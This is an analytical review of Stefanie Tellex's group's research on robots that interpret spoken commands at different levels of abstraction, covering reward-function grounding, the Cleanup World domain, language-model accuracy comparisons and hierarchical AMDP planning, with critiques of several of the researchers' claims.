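# Stefanie Tellex's research on robots that interpret instructions at varying levels of abstraction

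## Turning a spoken command into a goal a robot can plan for

Stefanie Tellex, a professor of computer science at Brown University, works on robots that people can instruct in ordinary language. Some of her research concerns an instruction's level of abstraction, meaning how coarsely or finely it specifies a task. People often shift between levels. *Accurately and Efficiently Interpreting Human-Robot Instructions of Varying Granularities* (Arumugam, Karamcheti et al., 2017) quotes an expert forklift operator who, within thirty seconds, says to a trainee "Grab a pallet", "Make sure your forks are centered" and "Tilt back a little bit".

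A human trainee easily follows commands at different levels of detail. "Grab a pallet" leaves the forklift driver to work out the steps of approaching the pallet, getting the forks under it and lifting, while "Tilt back a little bit" describes a single movement. A robot that handles both commands in the same way will tend to do badly on one of them. *Research makes robots better at following spoken instructions*, a 2017 Brown University press release, describes how a robot can overplan a simple instruction or underplan one that involves many steps. The robot then does the wrong thing or stands still for a long time before acting.

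Dilip Arumugam and Siddharth Karamcheti led the 2017 work while they were undergraduates in Tellex's laboratory, with the graduate student Nakul Gopalan and the postdoctoral researcher Lawson Wong. Their system infers both the goal and the level of detail from a command. In *Learning to Ground Natural Language Instructions to Plans*, Gopalan (2019) credits Tellex with the core idea of combining language with abstraction, which she saw as a way to show what the group's new hierarchical planner could do. When the group presented the system in July 2017, she described a broader aim of making robots "helpful partners in our homes and workplaces", and she called the work a step towards people talking to robots much as they talk to each other.

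### Goals instead of movements

Language grounding maps a natural-language command to something a robot can act on. The designer chooses what that something is, and many earlier systems, including Tellex's own, used a sequence of movements. As Arumugam, Karamcheti and colleagues (2017) recount in *Grounding Natural Language Instructions to Semantic Goal Representations for Abstraction and Generalization*, her 2011 method learned what words meant from sentences paired with robot trajectories, then searched the possible trajectories for the one that best fitted a new sentence.

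A fixed sequence of steps works as long as nothing changes. Suppose a robot has learned that "take the block to the blue room" means four steps north and two east. If someone shifts the block by one cell, the robot makes the same six moves and pushes nothing. Gopalan, desJardins and colleagues (2017), in the *Supplementary material* to a paper on planning, describe a simulated building whose doors may be locked. The robot learns which ones are locked only by trying them, so no list of steps written in advance can be right whether or not a door is locked.

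This objection is fair to fixed lists but a little less fair to some of the systems Arumugam and colleagues apply it to. In *Learning to Parse Natural Language Commands*, Matuszek and colleagues translated route directions into a control language with its own control structures, and a robot could interpret the directions while moving through unfamiliar surroundings. That is much more flexible than "four north, two east", but it is still a procedure. If it fails for a reason the speaker did not foresee, the robot has no record of what the procedure was for.

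The alternative is to extract the command's purpose and leave the movements to a planner. The usual formalism is the Markov decision process (MDP), written ⟨S, A, T, R, γ⟩. S is the set of possible states of the world, and A is the set of actions available to the robot. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. The reward function R(s, a, s′) gives the robot's reward for that transition. The discount factor γ makes a reward worth less the later it arrives. The planner uses these to compute a policy, which assigns an action to every state to maximize the expected total discounted reward.

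The command now only has to determine the reward function, R. For "take the block to the blue room", R can be 1 when the block is in the blue room and 0 otherwise. The command doesn't need to specify a route, because discounting favors shorter ones. With γ at 0.95, for example, a reward ten steps away is worth about 0.60 now, and a reward forty steps away about 0.13. If the robot slips or a door is locked, the policy also has an action for the new state, or the planner computes one. This approach requires someone to supply T, a model of what the robot's actions do.

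This step in the group's work began with *Grounding English Commands to Reward Functions* (MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues, 2015), whose coauthors included Tellex and Arumugam. *Translating English to Reward Functions* (MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues, 2014), written without Tellex, had already defined tasks by reward functions and learned word meanings from demonstrations. The 2015 system was trained on English commands, each paired with a demonstration of the command being carried out. The demonstrations were not labelled with their goals, so the system inferred them using inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer a reward function from an agent's behaviour.

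Such an inference is rarely certain. If a robot pushes a chair into the red room, the goal was probably "chair in the red room", but the robot may have ended up in there too, so "robot in the red room" also partly fits. The system therefore kept several candidate goals for each command, each with a probability, and trained its language model on the weighted pairs of commands and goals. Over enough examples, the word "chair" should appear repeatedly with goals that involve chairs.

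The researchers could use their trained model in environments that were new to it and on a robot whose actions differed from the ones in training. This is unsurprising because R refers to chairs and rooms, never to wheels or motors. A second robot has its own A and T, and only needs to describe the world in the same terms as the first. In the notes to the project's code, *commandsToTasks* by jmacglashan, MacGlashan told other users to expect about 85% accuracy. That figure is for the commands the model had trained on, so it doesn't show how well the model did on new ones.

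This system did not fully address the forklift problem, though, because all its goals were at one level of abstraction. A person could ask it to put a chair in a room, but it had no goal for backing up by one cell.

### What "the blue room" refers to

Stating goals of this kind requires a vocabulary for describing states. A state in a plain MDP can be just a numbered label. An object-oriented MDP, or OO-MDP, divides the state into objects. Each object belongs to a class, such as robot, room, door or block, and each class has attributes. A block has a position, a colour and a shape, and a room has boundaries and a colour. An OO-MDP also has propositional functions, which test whether something is true of particular objects. For example, `blockInRoom block0 room1` checks whether block0's location is inside room1. If it is, the reward is 1 and the task ends.

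Arumugam and colleagues show that a language model can send a robot to the wrong room if the goals it outputs name specific rooms, as in `blockInRoom block0 room1`. Suppose room1 is blue in the training map. Every command containing "blue room" is then paired with room1, so the model learns that "blue room" means room1. If the blue and green rooms later swap colours, the model still translates "take the block to the blue room" as `blockInRoom block0 room1`, and the planner finds a route to room1, which is now green.

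Tellex's group addresses this with lifted reward functions, an idea they took from MacGlashan and colleagues. A lifted reward function is a goal template that describes objects by their properties. The command becomes `blockInRoom block0 roomIsBlue`, meaning the block should end up in whichever room is blue. A separate grounding module then uses the current map to fill in the room's identifier, which may be room1 on one map and room2 on another. A lookup table is enough for this because each colour belongs to exactly one room in the group's test world. If somebody said "the chair" in a home with two chairs, the robot would need a more sophisticated method.

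Only the room is lifted in that example; the block is still block0. That is enough in a world with a single movable object, like the one in the 2017 language experiments, but the older model was more general. *Training an Agent to Ground Commands with Reward and Punishment*, a 2014 paper by MacGlashan, Littman and colleagues, uses the same kind of task model but makes both the object and the room variables. In its template, blockInRoom(?o, ?r), ?o can be any movable object and ?r any room. "Take the yellow chair to the red room" adds two binding constraints, isYellow(?o) and isRed(?r). The researchers write the goal as a string of tokens, `blockInRoom block room isYellow block isRed room`, and treat interpretation as translation between that string and English. The translator is IBM Model 2, a statistical method that learns which words correspond to each other and where they tend to appear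 in the sentence.

To interpret a command e in a starting state s, the system scores every concrete task t:

Pr(t | e, s) ∝ Σ_l Pr(l | s) · Pr(t | s, l) · Σ_c Pr(c | s, l, t) · Pr(e | l, c)

Here l is a lifted task and c is a set of binding constraints. The last factor comes from the translation model and is the probability that a person would say e given this template and these constraints. The other factors depend on the map. A template has zero probability if the map lacks the kinds of object it requires, and a constraint such as isYellow(?o) has zero probability if the object is blue.

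MacGlashan and colleagues tried this with one trainer, a co-author, who gave seven training commands on a series of small maps. The first four commands taught the room colours ("go to the green room"), and the last three asked the agent to move an object. The agent interpreted all three correctly before it received any feedback. Each of those maps held only one movable object, so the agent had to recognise little more than the type of task and the colour of the room. Still, it reused colour words from earlier maps, which a model that had tied "red" to one room's identifier could not have done.

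### Cleanup World and its three levels

The group's test domain is Cleanup World, a simulated floor plan similar to the box-pushing puzzle game Sokoban. A robot moves between rooms of different colours and pushes objects from one to another. In the 2017 language experiments, the doors were always open and the object was a chair. The domain has three levels of description. Each is an MDP, and the upper two are abstract MDPs (AMDPs), whose actions are subgoals for the level below.

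| Level | What a state contains | What the robot can do | Example command |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Coordinates of the robot and of each object, the robot's heading, the corners of every room and door | Move one step north, south, east or west | "Turn and move one spot to the right" |
| L1 | The room or door where the robot and each object are, and which doors each room connects to | Go to a neighbouring room or door, or take an object to one | "Go to the door then go into the red room" |
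| L2 | The room where the robot and each object are | Go to a connected room, or take an object to one | "Bring the chair to the blue room" |

The state descriptions follow Gopalan and colleagues, whose version of the domain also has a Pull action at L0 and the lockable doors. At L2, the top level, Arumugam and colleagues let the robot move only between connected rooms, while Gopalan and colleagues let it go from any room to any other in one action. Gopalan's group admits that this would be false for some floor plans, but accepts it as an approximation good enough for planning.

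At L1, a robot must pass through a door to get from the red room to the green one, and this constraint applies to any command at that level. L2 has no doors. Every level keeps the colours of the rooms, because people refer to rooms by colour.

A command's level of abstraction depends on its wording as well as on what the person wants. One volunteer in the 2017 study wrote "Go three down, four over, two up" to send the robot to the green room. This is an L0 command with the reward function `agentInRoom agent0 roomIsGreen`. "Go to the green room" has the same destination, but it is an L2 command with the reward function `agentInRegion agent0 roomIsGreen`.

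L0 can represent every goal in the table, but its size makes it hard to use alone. In *Planning with Abstract Markov Decision Processes*, Gopalan, desJardins and colleagues point out that the number of states grows combinatorially with the number of objects. Gopalan counts 25,000 states for three rooms and one object, about 56 million for three rooms and three objects, and more than 900 million for four rooms and three objects. With three rooms, each extra object multiplies the total by roughly 47, presumably because it can sit in about that many places.

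A planner has to find out how good these states are, and the value of a state depends on the values of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = max_a Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) · (R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′))

Value iteration, the textbook method, starts with a guess at each state's value and repeatedly applies this equation to every state. Each update of a single state is called a backup. When the only reward is at the goal, its effect spreads backwards by one step per round. The best plan in the four-room world is 48 steps long, so the starting state's value reflects the reward only after about 48 rounds, each covering more than 900 million states. Better planners ignore most of those states, but a planner that works only at L0 must still find a long chain of single steps.

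At L2, the same four-room world has just 256 states, because the robot and each of the three objects can be in any of four rooms. "Bring the chair to the blue room" takes only a few actions at this level. But "go north a little" cannot be a goal, because all positions within a room count as the same state and the reward cannot depend on a small step north. Fine control requires more detailed states, which make planning for distant goals slow.

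## Inferring the goal and the level of detail together

Neither L0 nor L2 suits every command, so the robot needs to choose a level each time someone speaks to it. Arumugam and colleagues make this choice part of interpreting the command. Given a command c, their system looks for the level l and the lifted reward function m that are most probable together:

l̂, m̂ = argmax_(l, m) Pr(l, m | c)

Here l is L0, L1 or L2, and m is a goal template at that level. A language model supplies the probabilities, which it learns from examples (c, l, m), each containing a command, its level and its goal. Training looks for the parameters θ that maximize the product of Pr(l, m | c, θ) over all the examples.

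The formula assigns one level to each command. The command "go to the red room, then take two steps north" mixes L2 with L0, but the system has to treat the whole sentence as one or the other. The group stated this as an assumption and left mixed commands to future work.

### From words to a room

For the command "Take the block to the blue room", the language model receives the words but no map, and scores the possible pairs of level and goal. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.72 to L2 with `blockInRegion block0 roomIsBlue`, 0.15 to the same goal at L1, and much less to every other pair (these numbers are invented). The system then picks the L2 pair. The goal uses "region" where the L0 version uses "room", because a region at L1 can also be a door.

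The grounding module then fills in the blue room's identifier. If that is room1, the planner receives `blockInRegion block0 room1` and the level, L2, and plans at that level. For "Go north a little bit", the best pair should be L0 with `goNorth`, which doesn't require looking up a room.

A wrong goal usually matters more than a wrong level. If the system plans this command at L1, planning may take longer, but the block should still end up in the blue room. If it picks the goal `roomIsGreen`, the block goes to the wrong room.

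### Four language models

The group compared four ways of estimating Pr(l, m | c). The oldest is IBM Model 2, the translation method from MacGlashan's work. It uses Bayes' rule to turn the problem around:

l̂, m̂ = argmax_(l, m) Pr(l, m) · Pr(c | l, m)

The model estimates how likely a person would be to say c if they had a given goal at a given level in mind, and weights this by how common that pair of goal and level is. Karamcheti's undergraduate thesis, *Grounding Natural Language to Goals for Abstraction, Generalization, and Interpretability* (2018), explains how the group used it. In training, the model first learned only which words correspond to which goal tokens, then also learned where in the sentence those words tend to appear. To interpret a command, the system scored every possible pair and chose the best. This worked much better than building a goal string token by token, partly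 because there were so few goals.

The other three models are neural networks. Multi-NN receives a bag of words, which records the words in a command but not their order, so "Take the chair from the red room to the blue room" and "Take the chair from the blue room to the red room" produce the same input. Multi-RNN and Single-RNN are recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time and update a fixed-size vector after each word, so word order can affect the result.

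Multi-NN and Multi-RNN split the probability in two:

Pr(l, m | c) = Pr(l | c) · Pr(m | l, c)

If a network assigns L2 a probability of 0.9, and the blue-room goal a probability of 0.8 given L2, the pair's probability is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Single-RNN has one output for each pair of level and goal, so it produces the 0.72 directly. The equation above holds for any probabilities, so splitting the pair's probability into two factors loses nothing in principle.

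The networks differ in what they can learn from each example. Multi-NN and Multi-RNN have one output for the level and a separate goal output for each level, each with its own hidden layer. A command labelled L1 trains the L1 goal output but not those for L0 or L2. Single-RNN has no separate parts for each level, so an L2 command that mentions the blue room can also improve its handling of blue rooms at L1. The group calls this positive transfer. Some of it should also happen in Multi-RNN, because all its outputs share the layers that read the words.

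### The commands

To get training data, the group hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. These annotators watched videos of a simulated robot doing ten tasks in Cleanup World and wrote the command they would give to make the robot do the same. The group asked them to write at a specified level of detail, which was fine-grained, medium or coarse. Some tasks had several parts, such as one in which the robot visited the red room, moved a red chair to the green room, returned to the red room and ended in the blue room. The group threw out fewer than 30 commands that showed a clear misunderstanding, such as "please robot", which left 3,047.

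| Level | Commands |
|---|---|
| L0 (fine-grained) | 1,309 |
| L1 (medium) | 872 |
| L2 (coarse) | 866 |

L0 has more commands because it includes 440 for moving one step north, south, east or west, which have no equivalent at the higher levels. If these single steps make up four of the ten tasks, and each of the other six has one goal per level, the models had only about 22 pairs of level and goal to choose from.

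Every video started from the same state. This matters most for L0 commands like "Go three down, four over, two up", which the corpus labels with the goal of being in the green room. Those directions lead to the green room only from that starting position. A language model that never receives the robot's position can learn to connect the directions with the green room, but the connection will be wrong if the robot starts somewhere else. The lookup table can't fix this because it only identifies which room is green.

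### How accurate the models were

The group tested the models by ten-fold cross-validation, training on nine tenths of the commands, testing on the remaining tenth, and repeating this until each tenth had been tested. The accuracies therefore measure how well the models handle new wordings of familiar tasks on a familiar map. In the journal version, Arumugam and colleagues added four standard classifiers that use the same bag of words as Multi-NN.

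| Model | Uses word order | Correct level | Correct goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | No | 70.89% | 23.70% |
| IBM Model 2 | Yes | 79.87% | 27.26% |
| Multi-NN | No | 93.51% | 36.05% |
| Support vector machine, RBF kernel | No | 91.53% | 46.64% |
| Logistic regression | No | 93.21% | 71.45% |
| Support vector machine, linear | No | 94.62% | 72.86% |
| Multi-RNN | Yes | 95.71% | 80.11% |
| Single-RNN | Yes | 95.91% | 80.46% |

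The level is easier to infer than the goal. Always guessing L0 would be right 43% of the time, and a linear classifier that ignores word order is right almost 95% of the time. This makes sense, since commands like "three down, four over" use quite different words from commands like "go to the green room". Single-RNN infers the wrong level for about 4% of commands and the wrong goal for almost 20%, so for at least 15% of commands it infers the right level but the wrong goal.

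Arumugam and colleagues attribute Single-RNN's lead over Multi-RNN to positive transfer between levels. That may be right, but the lead is only 0.35 percentage points, or about 11 commands out of 3,047. The figures are averages over three runs, and the group doesn't report how much the runs varied, so it is hard to rule out chance.

The 53-point lead over IBM Model 2 is far too large to be chance. The group attributes it to overlap in the goal strings: `agentInRoom agent0 room1` at L0 and `agentInRegion agent0 room1` at L1 share two of their three tokens, so the model has little to tell them apart. But this version of IBM Model 2 is also weaker than MacGlashan's original system, which combined the translation model with a model of which tasks are plausible in the current state. The group acknowledges that the 2017 comparison leaves out this second model, and says that adding it would only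 have helped. The 53-point lead therefore shows that the new networks beat the old translation component, but it is weaker evidence that they beat the whole earlier system. The linear support vector machine does better than IBM Model 2, and Single-RNN beats it by 7.6 points.

In their timing experiments, the group used only commands that Single-RNN had interpreted correctly, which were 2,634 of 3,047, or 86.4%. They don't explain why this is higher than the cross-validated accuracy of 80.46%, but the model may have already seen many of those commands in training. The cross-validated figure is the better guide to how it would do on new ones.

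### Whether inferring the level improves accuracy

In the abstract of their 2017 Robotics: Science and Systems paper, Arumugam and colleagues claim that a system interprets commands more accurately when it infers their level of detail at the same time. Their main evidence is an experiment in which they trained Single-RNN on commands from one level and tested it on commands from another. They excluded single-step commands, which left 869 commands at L0, and converted each goal to its equivalent at the training level. For example, an L1 goal of `agentInRegion` became `agentInRoom` for a model trained on L0.

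| | Tested on L0 | Tested on L1 | Tested on L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on L0 | 77.67% | 28.05% | 23.26% |
| Trained on L1 | 32.79% | 82.99% | 74.65% |
| Trained on L2 | 14.19% | 58.62% | 87.91% |

A model trained on L2 commands gets 87.91% of new L2 commands right, but only 14.19% of L0 commands, which is about as good as guessing randomly among the six goals. L1 and L2 are much closer to each other, presumably because people name rooms at both levels. On an even mix of the three levels, the model trained on L1 would average about 63%, and the other two would do worse. Single-RNN does clearly better, with 80.46% on the full corpus.

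These numbers show that a model needs to train on the kinds of commands it will receive, but I don't think they show that it needs to infer the level. The L2 model was never trained on commands like "three down, four over, two up", so it would probably have failed on them whether or not it also had to name a level.

When someone sorts the commands by level beforehand and gives each to the right model, the three accuracies in the same table are 77.67%, 82.99% and 87.91%, an average of about 83%. The group notes that this is slightly better than the joint model, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the joint model also had to handle the 440 single-step commands. The joint model still comes close without anyone sorting the commands, which is an advantage for a robot that takes instructions from ordinary people.

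To test the claim, the group would have needed a model that trains on all the commands together and predicts only the goal, treating "the robot is in the green room" as the same answer at every level. They didn't try one. Such a model would have fewer answers to choose from and could learn from every command, so it might do as well as Single-RNN or better. Even then, the system would have a good reason to infer the level, because the planner uses it to respond faster.

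### Whether word order explains Multi-NN's failure

Multi-NN finds the right level for 93.51% of commands but the right goal for only 36.05%. The group attributes the low goal accuracy to the model's bag-of-words input, which loses the word order they consider critical to a command's meaning. This explanation was plausible in the conference paper, where every other model used word order and Multi-NN did far worse than the two recurrent networks.

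The classifier results in the journal version make it hard to believe that Multi-NN does poorly because it loses word order. The linear support vector machine has exactly the same input, also without word order, yet it gets 72.86% of the goals right, about twice as many as Multi-NN. The loss of word order therefore explains at most the 7.6 points between the support vector machine and Single-RNN. Multi-NN is 44 points behind Single-RNN, so about 37 points must have another cause.

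Arumugam and colleagues note that logistic regression and the support vector machines can beat Multi-NN, but they treat these models' failure to match the recurrent networks as further evidence that word order matters. That result is at least consistent with word order mattering a little, but it doesn't explain most of Multi-NN's failure.

The separate outputs for each level probably did not cause Multi-NN's poor result, because Multi-RNN has them too and reaches 80.11%. The two networks also had the same optimizer settings. The remaining explanations are the way Multi-NN processes its bag of words before the outputs, or perhaps a mistake in the implementation. The group did not report an experiment that would distinguish between them.

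### What the system got wrong

Some commands don't mention the object that the robot is supposed to move. For the task of taking the chair to the green room, one annotator wrote a command that included "west until you hit the chair, push chair north", and Single-RNN interpreted it correctly. Another listed the same moves south, west and north without mentioning the chair, and the model got it wrong. The words alone look just like directions for the robot to go to the green room by itself. The model also made the opposite mistake with 16.7% of the commands for going to the green room, interpreting them as commands to move an object there, and got the other 83.3% right. The language model has no map, so it can't trace the directions to check whether the robot would bump into the chair on the way.

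Compass directions caused trouble because the robot in the videos faced south. Most annotators called this direction south, but some took the robot's point of view and called it north. The model classified 31.25% of the north commands as south, and 15% of the east commands as west. These percentages equal 5 out of 16 and 3 out of 20, so they may rest on very few commands. Such errors still matter because somebody who says "go north a little" is usually trying to make a small correction, and a step south makes things worse. More training on the same data would not help much, because different annotators used the same word for opposite directions.

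Other errors came from the labels. Some annotators typed the wrong colour, for instance asking for the chair to go to the green room when the video showed the blue one, so a model that correctly read "green" was marked wrong. Others had difficulty with the three levels and wrote commands that belonged partly to a level other than the one the group had requested. The label still gave the requested level, so the 95.91% measures how often the model recovers that level, even when the command doesn't fully match it.

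The group kept all these commands to preserve the natural variation in the data. They suggest that a better study would have other people check each command against its video and the assigned level. Without that check, it is unclear how much of the remaining 20% error comes from the model and how much from the labels.

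## Planning from the top of the hierarchy down, and how much time it saves

Once the grounding module produces the goal `blockInRegion block0 room1` at L2, a planner has to turn it into single steps. Arumugam and colleagues used the hierarchical planner that Gopalan and colleagues built. It plans the route between rooms first and computes single steps only for the part of the route the robot is about to take.

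### From a goal to single steps

The planner solves a separate AMDP for each subgoal. Gopalan and colleagues define an AMDP as a six-tuple, (S̃, Ã, T̃, R̃, Ẽ, F), where a tilde marks the abstract version of an ordinary MDP component. S̃ is the set of abstract states. Each action in Ã is either a primitive action, such as one step north, or a subgoal with its own AMDP. T̃ gives the probability of each abstract state once the robot has finished an action, however many steps that took. R̃ rewards reaching the subgoal, and Ẽ is the set of states in which the AMDP stops. F converts a full description of the world into an abstract state. At L2, for example, F keeps only the rooms that the robot and the block are in.

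The AMDPs form a hierarchy that ends in the primitive actions. The planner works through it with one recursive procedure, starting at the AMDP for the command's goal:

1. If the current node is a primitive action, the robot executes it.
2. Otherwise, the planner uses F to project the state of the world into the node's abstract states, and computes a policy.
3. It takes the policy's action for the current abstract state, runs the whole procedure on the node for that action, and projects the new state of the world. It repeats this step until it reaches a state in Ẽ, then returns to the node above.

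Suppose the robot is in the red room, the block is in the green room, and the green room connects the red room to the blue one. At L2 this world has only nine states. The L2 policy is to go to the green room, then take the block to the blue room. Going to the green room is a subgoal, so the planner opens an L1 AMDP, whose policy is to go to the door and then into the green room. Going to the door is also a subgoal, and it is the first one the planner solves using coordinates. It computes a policy of single steps, which the robot follows until it is in the doorway.

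Control then returns to L1, which sends the robot into the green room. Control next returns to L2, where the next action is to take the block to the blue room. The planner doesn't compute how to get behind the block and push it until this point.

For a low-level command, planning starts further down the same hierarchy. The goal for "Go north a little bit" is `goNorth` at L0, so the planner doesn't use the AMDPs for rooms or doors. For "Go to the door then go into the red room", planning starts at L1. Gopalan and colleagues had proposed starting below the top level before the language experiments. Any AMDP can serve as the root because each is a complete decision problem.

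### Why planning from the top is faster

Thomas Dietterich's MAXQ (2000), an earlier hierarchical method, also divides a task into subtasks, but it computes their values from the bottom up. *Learning Abstracted Models and Hierarchies of Markov Decision Processes* (2018), an anonymous draft, gives the formula:

Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

In MAXQ, V(a, s) is the expected reward from carrying out subtask a in state s, and C(i, s, a) is the expected reward from then completing the parent task i. V(a, s) depends on the values of a's subtasks, and so on down to single steps, so MAXQ needs values for the steps of both trips to choose between going to the green room and going to the blue room. An AMDP already has a model, T̃, of where each trip ends, so the planner can choose a trip first and plan the steps of only that one.

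Gopalan and colleagues compared the AMDP planner with MAXQ on Dietterich's Taxi problem, in which a taxi collects a passenger from one of four coloured locations and drives them to their destination. The AMDP planner completed every task with 8,000 backups, while MAXQ needed about 256,000 to learn an optimal policy. In a Cleanup World with three rooms and one object, MAXQ found no solution in 8 million backups. These comparisons favour the AMDP planner because its designers gave it its models, whereas MAXQ had to learn from experience what its actions do. Gopalan and colleagues acknowledge this difference and say that MAXQ was the closest comparison available. A flat planner is a fairer baseline because it also starts with a model of the robot's single steps.

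The hierarchy replaces a flat planner's one long search with several short ones, and it lets the planner use heuristics suited to each subgoal. A heuristic is a quick estimate of how far a state is from the goal. Manhattan distance, which counts the rows and columns between two cells, is a good heuristic when the subgoal is to reach a door. It works badly for a task that sends the robot through the red room twice before ending in the blue room, because the robot often has to move away from its final destination. The hierarchy splits that task into separate trips, and Manhattan distance is useful for each one.

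### What the speed costs

The planner doesn't always find the shortest route. In the Taxi problem, the passenger changes destination with probability 0.3 after getting in. The AMDP planner took 22.5 steps on average, about 14% more than the flat planner's 19.8. The AMDP for driving to a location has no information about the passenger, so the taxi drives all the way to the old destination before the level above can respond to the change.

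Dietterich distinguished the best possible policy from two weaker standards. A hierarchically optimal policy earns the most reward of any policy that fits the hierarchy. A recursively optimal policy is the best one at each node, given how the nodes below it behave. MAXQ meets this second standard. An AMDP guarantees less than either, because its policy is the best one only according to its own model, which may be wrong about what happens at the levels below.

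In the abstract of their paper, Gopalan and colleagues claim recursive optimality whenever the local reward and transition functions are correct. Their argument in the paper itself also requires that the AMDPs use no state abstraction. The same condition applies to an error bound they cite from Brunskill and Li (2014):

|Q₁*(s, a) − Q₂*(s, a)| ≤ max ε(s, a)

Q₁* and Q₂* are the optimal values of an action under two models of the same problem, such as the true model and a designer's approximation. The error term ε bounds the difference between these values and is a polynomial function of the difference between the models, so a slightly wrong model gives slightly wrong values. The bound doesn't cover state abstraction, so it doesn't apply to the hierarchy that the group used for language, because L1 and L2 in Cleanup World both discard coordinates.

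Because L2 discards coordinates, a block in the middle of the red room and a block in its corner are the same state. The robot in the language experiments can push but not pull, so it can get the block out of the middle but not out of the corner, and no single probability in T̃ is right for both positions.

Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti (2025), in *Realizable Abstractions*, analyse a similar problem, in which a robot's chance of reaching a particular neighbouring room depends on where it entered the current one. Their abstract model therefore includes the previous abstract state as well as the current one. They also require that the robot can reproduce each abstract transition in the underlying world with high enough probability and in few enough steps. They prove that, under these conditions, abstract policies translate into near-optimal policies for that world. A designer still has to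 supply the mapping from full states to abstract ones.

A block stuck in a corner is also a problem because the AMDP planner can't backtrack. It assumes that every subgoal it selects is achievable. When one isn't, the planner can respond only if the failure appears in the abstract state of the level above. Gopalan and colleagues therefore included every failure condition among the terminal states and designed the upper levels to represent these failures. They also wrote the transition models, the reward functions and the hierarchy by hand.

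Later researchers automated parts of this work. *Deep Abstract Q-Networks* (Roderick, Grimm and Tellex, 2017) combined deep reinforcement learning with a state abstraction supplied by an expert. The method beat Deep Q-Networks, which has no such abstraction, on Montezuma's Revenge and Venture, two Atari games in which rewards are rare.

*Planning with Abstract Learned Models While Learning Transferable Subtasks* (Winder, Milani and colleagues, 2019) presents PALM, a method that learns the transition model T̃ and reward model R̃ from experience. When a subtask fails, PALM returns to the level above and replans. On a Cleanup World task with a few hundred states, it took about 100 milliseconds per episode, falling to 10 once it had learned the models. R-MAXQ, a version of MAXQ that learns models, took about 10,000 milliseconds.

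Winder and colleagues had less success at learning the hierarchy itself. When the training maps had different colours or door positions, their hierarchy-learning algorithm produced a flat structure with no subtasks. Yet PALM learned faster with this flat structure than with an expert's hierarchy, in which the robot moves to a block and then moves the block to a room. With the expert's hierarchy, it needed more steps than Q-learning, a standard method that does no planning. A second expert design, informed by the flat structure, did best. These results concern learning, not planning with a finished model, but they suggest that a hierarchy can look sensible and still perform poorly.

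In *Learning Abstract World Models for Value-preserving Planning with Options* (2024), Rodriguez-Sanchez and Konidaris start from a given set of skills and learn abstract states suited to them. They characterize the abstractions for which planning loses only a bounded amount of value. This addresses the gap in the 2017 guarantees, although someone still has to provide the skills.

### Fewer backups in Cleanup World

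The flat planner in the 2017 experiments was bounded real-time dynamic programming (BRTDP), which simulates runs through the world and concentrates its backups on the states those runs reach. Gopalan and colleagues measured how many backups each planner needed to complete almost all tasks. They counted a task as complete if the robot took at most five times the optimal number of steps.

| World | States | AMDP planner | Flat planner | Ratio |
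|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 rooms, 3 objects | about 56 million | about 5,000 | 320,000 | 64 |
| 4 rooms, 3 objects | more than 900 million | about 80,000 | 512,000 | 6.4 |

The AMDP planner needed far fewer backups in both worlds, but its advantage shrank from 64-fold in the three-room world to 6.4-fold in the four-room world. Its backups rose 16-fold, while the flat planner's rose only 1.6-fold. Gopalan and colleagues describe AMDPs as orders of magnitude faster than other planners in large problems, which is roughly right for three rooms but an overstatement for four. They don't explain why the advantage shrank. Two maps are too few to establish a trend, and the four-room map may be difficult for reasons other than its size. Still, these results don't support the idea that the hierarchy helps more as the world grows.

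In the smallest world, with three rooms, one object and 25,000 states, both planners found the optimal solution within 500 backups, so a hierarchy seems unnecessary for problems of that size.

Backups are also an imperfect measure of waiting time, because some backups take longer than others and a hierarchical planner spends time setting up each subproblem.

### How long the robot takes to respond

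The response-time test measured the wait directly, from the moment a command reached the language model to the moment the simulated robot would start moving. Arumugam and colleagues used the 2,634 commands that Single-RNN had interpreted correctly, and compared three planners:

- **BASE**, the flat planner BRTDP, without a heuristic.
- **AMDP**, the hierarchical planner, which used BRTDP at L0 with the Manhattan distance as a heuristic.
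- **NH**, the same hierarchical planner with no heuristic.

Planning times ranged from 5 milliseconds for `goNorth` to 180 seconds for some high-level commands, so the group mainly reported ratios, each averaged over 1,000 planning trials. They ran the test in a world with 2¹⁴ (16,384) states and in a larger one with 2¹⁸ (262,144). They describe the larger world as double the size, presumably meaning that each side is twice as long. The robot and the chair would then each have four times as many positions, which multiplies the number of states by 16.

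| AMDP compared with BASE | 2¹⁴ states | 2¹⁸ states |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up on more than half of commands | 2 times | 8 times |
| Speed-up on a quarter of commands | 4 times | 100 times |
| Largest speed-up | 20 times | up to 3 orders of magnitude |
| Commands on which AMDP was slower | 23% | 10% |
| Worst slowdown | up to 3 times as long | less than 4% longer |

In the small world, AMDP was usually faster than BASE, but it was slower on 23% of commands. About half of these were within 5% of BASE's time, and the largest delay was under two seconds. The group attributes the slowdown to the overhead of setting up several planning problems. This fits the backup results, since the small world has fewer states than the one where both planners needed under 500 backups.

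In the large world, AMDP responded in under one second on 90% of tasks, while BASE took more than 20 seconds on half of them. AMDP was therefore more than 20 times faster on at least 40% of tasks. Its times hardly changed from the small world to the large one, because L1 and L2 contain rooms and doors, not grid cells. In this test, unlike the backup comparison, the hierarchy's advantage grew with the size of the world. But the group enlarged the rooms without adding rooms or objects, a kind of growth that doesn't affect L1 and L2.

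NH was faster than BASE overall in both worlds, so the hierarchy helps by itself. But NH was much slower than AMDP in the large world, which shows how much the heuristic mattered. NH also had two outliers, which Gopalan marks at 7.73 and 4.42 on a chart of relative planning times. The group says planning became harder in these cases because the solution had to fit the hierarchy.

Much of the reported speed-up depends on combining the hierarchy with a heuristic. BASE, the flat planner, had no heuristic because the Manhattan distance doesn't suit composite tasks. But it would suit simple tasks like "go to the green room", so a flat planner with a heuristic, which the group did not test, might have closed part of the gap on those commands.

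The gap in planning time shows the benefit of the hierarchical planner with its heuristic. Single-RNN had inferred the level and goal of every command, and all three planners worked on the same goals. Gopalan, who did the timing analysis, says in his thesis that it establishes the importance of hierarchies for real-time behaviour. Brown University's press release instead credits the gap to inferring a task's specificity, a comparison the experiment didn't make. It contrasts a robot that infers both the task and its specificity, and responds in one second 90% of the time, with one that doesn't infer specificity and needs 20 seconds or more on half of all tasks.

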